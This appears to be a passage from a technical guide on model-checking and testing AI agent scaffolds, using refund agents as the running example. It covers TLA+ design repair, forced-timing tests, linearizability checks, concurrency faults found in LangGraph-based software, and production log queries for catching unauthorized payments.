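### Repairing a design with counterexamples

Writing a model takes some skill, and a language model can now do much of the work. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, had Claude Opus 4.6 design the rules by which several agents coordinate, with TLC looking for mistakes:

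1. Claude lists the agents, the locks they share and the channels through which they send messages.
2. It writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary code and translates into TLA+. Where an agent may choose, for example between approving and asking for changes, the code contains both branches and TLC tries both.
3. TLC searches for a violation.
4. If there is one, Claude receives the counterexample and edits the steps, and TLC searches again.

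They tried this on 48 tasks, such as building software in parallel or running a laboratory. Thirty designs passed on the first attempt, and the rest passed after one to four repairs. The smallest final model had 30 states and the largest had 7.7 million, and TLC finished checking each one in less than a minute.

Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. In one common pattern, a coordinating agent expects a fixed number of messages and stops once it has them. If a helper's tool fails and the helper retries, it sends an extra message that no agent is left to receive. Designs that used only locks and no messages all passed on the first attempt.

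To test whether the repairs help real agents, Xia and colleagues compared repaired and unrepaired designs on 15 tasks. With the repairs, the share of runs that got stuck, with agents waiting forever or repeating themselves without progress, fell from 31.1% to 14.1%. Some runs still got stuck because agents received the steps as instructions and sometimes did them out of order. A monitor rejected messages and locks that weren't in the design, but it didn't enforce the order of the steps.

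Across all 48 tasks with GPT-5 mini, 8.8% of runs with the monitor got stuck, compared with 4.5% when a stricter, separate component handled every lock and message for the agents. But the agents completed every objective in 81.5% of runs with the monitor and only 44.7% with the stricter component, which left them unable to adapt when a tool failed.

TraceFix checks that agents don't deadlock, don't hold the same lock at once, and don't finish with locks still held or messages unread. None of these checks ensures that a payment was allowed before it was made. A shop could use the same loop for its refund agents, but would have to add an invariant such as `PaidOnlyIfAllowed`.

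The shop would also have to read the repairs. When TLC ran out of time, some repairs simplified how the model handled retries, while the running system kept its full retry behaviour. A repair like this could hide the double payment the shop is looking for.

### What the model leaves out

A checker can't find a fault in something the model doesn't contain. In the refund model, `Pay` requires that the refund be unpaid, so a double payment can't occur in the model. To look for one, the builder would have to replace `paidUnder` with a list of payments and add a step in which the worker crashes and loses its record of what it has sent. The model also doesn't include a clerk changing an order or a second approval after a revocation.

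The code may also differ from the model. `Pay` is one step in TLA+, but in a real scaffold it may be a database write followed by a network request, and a revocation could happen between them. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes security checks for agents, acknowledges that its prototype uses up each permit and applies the effect atomically in memory, whereas a real provider may fail halfway.

For SoundGate, Khan compared the code with the model directly. For two runs with two effects each, Khan checked all 20 possible operations from each of the 729 states, and the code and the model always agreed. They also agreed on 12 million random operations in a larger configuration. This testing is strong evidence that the code matches the model, but the proofs themselves are still about the model.

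`PaidOnlyIfAllowed` is a safety property, so it can hold even if the manager never answers. TLA+ also allows steps in which no variable changes, so a builder has to add a fairness assumption to show that every request eventually gets a verdict. Weak fairness on a step means that the step eventually happens if it stays possible. With weak fairness on `Allow \/ Deny`, the refund model guarantees a verdict, but only because the builder has assumed that the manager will answer.

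Parakhin's protocol needs the same kind of assumption to guarantee that an outdated copy is eventually refreshed, and Parakhin hasn't checked that guarantee. Xia and colleagues deliberately leave out such guarantees because a reviewer may have good reason to keep rejecting a draft.

Finally, an effect may bypass the gate. *CONTINUITY* includes a test in which an effect takes another path and goes through at once, although every cryptographic check on the normal path still works. In the refund model, a forgotten payment tool amounts to a few extra characters:

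```
NextAtomic == Others \/ (verdict = "allow" /\ Pay) \/ Pay
```

The one-step counterexample from the anytime design then reappears. TLC would find it immediately, but only if the builder knew about the tool and included it in the model.

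## Testing whether the built system keeps the order

A model check covers only the design, so the builder still has to test the code. A load test can easily pass when the code has a serious fault. This kind of test runs many refunds at once while other programs change the orders, then counts the bad payments.

### Random timing and forced timing

Zheng and colleagues tested a preflight check, which reads the row, tests it in the application and then writes unconditionally. Unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of trials when the test forced a change between the read and the write, but in at most 0.2% of attempts when changes came at random times.

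In the random runs, up to sixteen programs each made 20 changes a second, while the agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds to imitate a model thinking. In one of the busiest settings, a change occurred during 78% of attempts. But the preflight check read the row after the pause, and its read and write together took only about 0.2 milliseconds.

If changes arrive at random, a 78% chance of a change within 0.3 seconds means each record changes about five times a second. The chance of a change in a given 0.2 milliseconds is then about 1 in 1,000. Each setting had 400 attempts, and a test of that size would miss the fault about two times in three.

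A forced test shows whether the gap exists, and a random test estimates how often ordinary traffic hits it. A tester should accept a gate only if it passes the forced test, because the random test's result depends on the load and the length of the gap, which a busy processor or a slow network can stretch in production.

### Forcing a bad order

To force the stale refund, the test needs a barrier, a point in the code where the worker waits until the test lets it continue:

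```
pause_at("after_check")
job = start_refund(order=1042, amount=80)
wait_until_paused(job)
clerk_refund(order=1042, amount=80)
resume(job)
wait_until_finished(job)
assert effect_log.total_refunded(order=1042) == 80
```

A second version of the test, in which the clerk only adds a note, should assert that the agent's refund goes through.

If the worker holds a row lock at the barrier, the test deadlocks, because the clerk's refund waits for the worker while the worker waits for the test. Zheng and colleagues timed out the competing write after 250 milliseconds, recorded that it had missed the gap, and applied it after the agent's commit.

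Other bad orders need different controls:

| Order to force | How to force it | What the effect log must show |
|---|---|---|
| the payment is ready before the verdict | delay the check well past the usual payment time, then return a deny | no payment, or exactly one after the verdict when the check returns an allow instead |
| a worker outlives its lease | suspend its process until a second worker has taken over and paid, then wake it | one payment, and no accepted write with a lower token after a higher one |
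| a stop arrives during a turn | hold the turn at one phase, press Stop, wait for the confirmation, then let the turn continue | no effect after the confirmation |

Joshi lists six phases in which to test a stop: before the model request, during the reply, while an approval is open, during a slow hook, during a tool run and while waiting to retry. The test has to continue until every worker has ended, in case a payment goes through late.

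A scripted model makes these tests repeatable by replaying prepared replies. Joshi's test server holds a reply until a named gate opens, so the timing never depends on a sleep. The script must also include failures. Joshi counted 62 exits from the function that runs a turn. Tests with injected faults reached 61 of them, while another set of recorded scenarios reached only 16.

A test can slow down a check without changing the agent. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) places interceptors around tools, model calls, guardrail checks and delegations, and keeps a separate record of each injected fault that occurs. Without that record, a test can pass because the fault never happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected faults into an agent's tool actions, but the first trials with lost or delayed replies had no direct record of which had occurred, so Xu had to run more trials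 with receipts.

The effect log has to record what happened at the commit point, as in Khan's probes, and it has to be independent of the scaffold's own records. Zheng and colleagues recorded every write with a database trigger and judged the results with a checker written separately from the guard. Xu kept the record of effects apart from the agent runtime's ledger. When Xu removed the ledger and its related protections, all 170 effects examined occurred without a final entry in the runtime's records. A test that read only those records would have missed them. The agent's last message is no better as evidence, and *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) ignores it and judges each run by the state stored in the backend.

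Finally, as with a model, the tester should remove the protection and confirm that the test fails.

### Ordering events by number

Clock times can hide a violation. Suppose the gate confirms a stop at 450 milliseconds and a payment goes through at 453, but the payment server's clock is 5 milliseconds slow. The log then puts the payment at 448, before the stop.

A sequence number avoids this if a single component assigns it in the same step that records the event. In a test, the gate and a fake payment service can share one counter. A PostgreSQL sequence assigns a number when a transaction requests it, so the transaction with number 7 can commit after the one with number 8. The transaction should request its number while holding the lock that protects the refund, and keep the lock until it commits.

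Each payment entry in the log should also include the id of the verdict that the worker received, because the entries can be in the correct order even if the worker didn't wait for the verdict.

### Exploring thread schedules

Loom runs a small Rust test repeatedly, with a different legal thread order each time, until it has tried them all. It also tries the surprising results that the language's memory rules permit. One of Khan's Loom tests for SoundGate checks that when two decisions on the same held effect arrive together, exactly one releases it. Another checks that a run can't get an effect through while it is being cancelled.

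The number of possible orders grows so fast that testing all of them works for a gate but not for a whole scaffold. Shuttle, a similar tool, samples orders at random, so it can handle more code but may miss an order that causes a failure. Neither tool controls what a database or a payment company does.

Some faults occur only after several unlikely steps in a row. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) describes one in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. A shared flag records whether any compiled code blocks exist, and the engine checks memory bounds only if the flag is true.

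| Main thread | Worker thread |
|---|---|
| removes the last block and counts zero left | |
| | adds a block and sets the flag to true |
| sets the flag to false, using its old count | |
| | makes an invalid memory access, skips the check and crashes |

In one testing system, a language model reads the code, suggests a possible fault and writes down the few ordering constraints needed to trigger it. A scheduler then enforces those constraints and chooses the rest of the order at random. The system found six previously unknown bugs in two real projects, and developers have confirmed three of them.

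REINS looks for crashes, failed assertions and hangs, so it doesn't detect a wrong result, such as a refund issued after a denial, when the program finishes normally. A builder can make this error detectable by adding an assertion at the commit point that the verdict in force is "allow".

### Detecting data races

A data-race detector, such as ThreadSanitizer for C and C++, records memory accesses and synchronisation while a program runs. It can report a data race even if the run turned out well, for example when the worker happened to read an unprotected `stop` flag in time.

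A data race detector can't report faults in code that the test never runs. *ConCovUp* (2026) addresses this by combining language models with program analysis to write tests that reach shared-memory accesses. A detector also misses races between properly synchronised steps. SpiderMonkey's flag is atomic and a lock protects its list of blocks, so the fault above involves no data race on either.

### Checking recorded histories

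Another method is to let many clients use the gate at once, record every operation, and check afterwards whether the results are linearizable. *Fixed Parameter Tractable Linearizability Monitoring* (2025) lists what each record needs: an id, the process, the object, the operation, its argument and result, and when it started and ended. The checker then looks for an order of operations that fits those times and would produce every recorded result.

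| Operation | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| manager revokes the permission | 1 | 4 | done |
| gate A checks it | 3 | 6 | allow |
| gate B checks it | 7 | 8 | allow |

Gate A's allow is acceptable because its check overlapped the revocation, but Gate B's is a violation because its check started after the revocation had finished.

The number of possible orders can grow exponentially when many operations overlap, but some data structures have fast checking algorithms. *Efficient Linearizability Monitoring* (Abdulla, Grahn and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that check operations on sets in time proportional to the number of operations, and on queues almost as fast. A gate's record of used approvals behaves much like a set. The checker also needs scrutiny, since the paper reports errors in the correctness proofs of an earlier tool.

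A clean history covers only the operations in it, so it says nothing about a payment that bypassed the gate.

### Comparing the code with the model

Conformance testing runs the same operations on the model and the code and compares their behaviour. Khan tested SoundGate with 12 million random operations in 200,000 sequences and found no difference. After each operation, the test compared the verdict and the lists of released, rejected, pending, cancelled and closed items.

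A proof of refinement would be stronger because it would show that the code can do only what the model permits. Khan's random sequences average 60 operations and use at most eight runs with six keys each, so they could miss a fault that appears only after a longer history. They also run one operation at a time. Khan tried to apply a proof tool to the deployed gate, but the tool got stuck on the standard library's data structures before reaching the gate's own logic.

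Khan planted five faults in the gate to find out what the tests could catch. An exhaustive comparison on a small configuration caught four. The fifth could matter only when a decision and a cancellation overlapped, and Loom caught it. Random testing had also found a real fault during development. If a tool resubmitted a held effect and marked it as needing no approval, the gate released the effect but left the old request pending, so a later approval released the effect again.

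### Two faults in shipped software

In other work, Khan reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. A user had reported in May 2026 that the agent's to-do list was visible during a run but vanished at the end. The application runs on LangGraph, where by default a new value for a shared field replaces the old one. A later step returned an empty value for the list, which erased it.

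Khan put two items in the list and ran the same kind of update on an unmodified copy of LangGraph, without a language model. Both items disappeared. They survived with deer-flow's own reducer, a function that merges the new value into the old one. But the reducer then conflicted with a LangChain component that defined the same field with a different type, and removing the reducer brought the fault back. The two components have to define the field the same way. If a scaffold kept denials in such a field, the same update would erase them.

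This fault doesn't depend on timing, so one run with an assertion on the final list is enough to find it. Without the assertion, nothing reports an error.

The other fault concerns LangGraph's ToolNode, which runs the tool calls in a model's reply. Khan gave models five tools for launching a service, from creating a database to switching on live traffic. When a model put several calls in one reply, ToolNode started them together, and the faster ones took effect first. In some runs, traffic went live before the database existed.

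Khan simulated the tools' effects and delays, but the executor and the order of the calls were real. When all the tools took equally long, every effect occurred in the intended order. With unequal delays, 24 of the 33 replies with several calls produced effects out of order. GPT-4o mini wrote 30 of those 33 replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 always made one call at a time and never triggered the fault.

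The conversation history showed the correct order in all 33 cases because ToolNode returns results in the order of the calls, so the problem is visible only in a log of the effects. Khan eliminated every reordering by running the calls one at a time in the model's order. Reordering matters for safety when one of the calls is a check, such as identifying a customer before opening an order.

### What 300 clean trials prove

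If a fault occurs with probability p in each trial, the chance of missing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest fault rate compatible with seeing no faults at 95% confidence.

| Clean trials | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

For a shop with 10,000 refunds a month, 300 trials without a failure are compatible with as many as 100 bad refunds a month. Lowering that limit to one a month takes about 30,000 such trials.

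The bound holds only for the schedules and load that the trials sampled. Four hundred clean attempts at random times give a failure-rate limit of 0.75%, which the faulty preflight check can easily meet. Repeating a barrier test 300 times is effectively one trial if every repetition produces the same order. The forced test is strong because it chooses the dangerous order, so adding barriers usually provides more information than adding repetitions.

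A single failure also deserves more weight than many passes. One of Joshi's stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. Rerunning such a test until it passes hides the evidence the tester was looking for.

### What to log and alert on in production

The tests can't cover every order that real traffic will produce, so the shop should check the same assertions on its production log. Each effect needs an entry with its sequence number, run, exact details or their digest, and the id of the verdict that authorised it. Verdicts, stops and revocations need numbers from the same counter. Three queries then cover the most important violations:

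```
-- an effect without a matching earlier allow
SELECT e.id FROM effects e
LEFT JOIN verdicts v ON v.id = e.verdict_id
  AND v.result = 'allow' AND v.digest = e.digest AND v.seq < e.seq
WHERE v.id IS NULL;

-- a verdict used more than once
SELECT verdict_id FROM effects
GROUP BY verdict_id HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;

-- an effect after its run was stopped
SELECT e.id FROM effects e
JOIN stops s ON s.run_id = e.run_id WHERE e.seq > s.seq;
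```

Another alert should cover payments that the scaffold started but never resolved. Joshi's rule is to log a call with side effects before its tool starts, so that a crash leaves a trace. *Callability Is Not Operability* also separately records when the backend commits an effect and when it sends a response. This lets an operator distinguish a refund that never happened from one whose confirmation got lost.

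The shop also has to decide what happens when the log fails. Xu's most protected configuration didn't mark an action as complete without saved evidence, and faults in writing that evidence left 75 of 100 trials unresolved. That configuration also ran at about one-seventh the speed of the least protected one. Stopping new refund payments until the log works again is usually worth the delay, but stopping order lookups isn't.

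These queries can't find a payment that bypassed the gate and its log, so the shop should also check daily for payments that appear only in the payment company's records.

Counting refusals is also useful. A version or predicate guard refuses a refund when a fact has changed between the check and the refund, so the count shows how often real traffic needs the protection. If the count suddenly falls to zero, the guard may have stopped working.

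Before relying on an alert, the shop should trigger it on purpose in a test environment. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that uses the same type of trace entry for artificially delayed calls and normal ones, and notes which delays were injected. The shop can then test its alerts on the kind of data they will receive in production.
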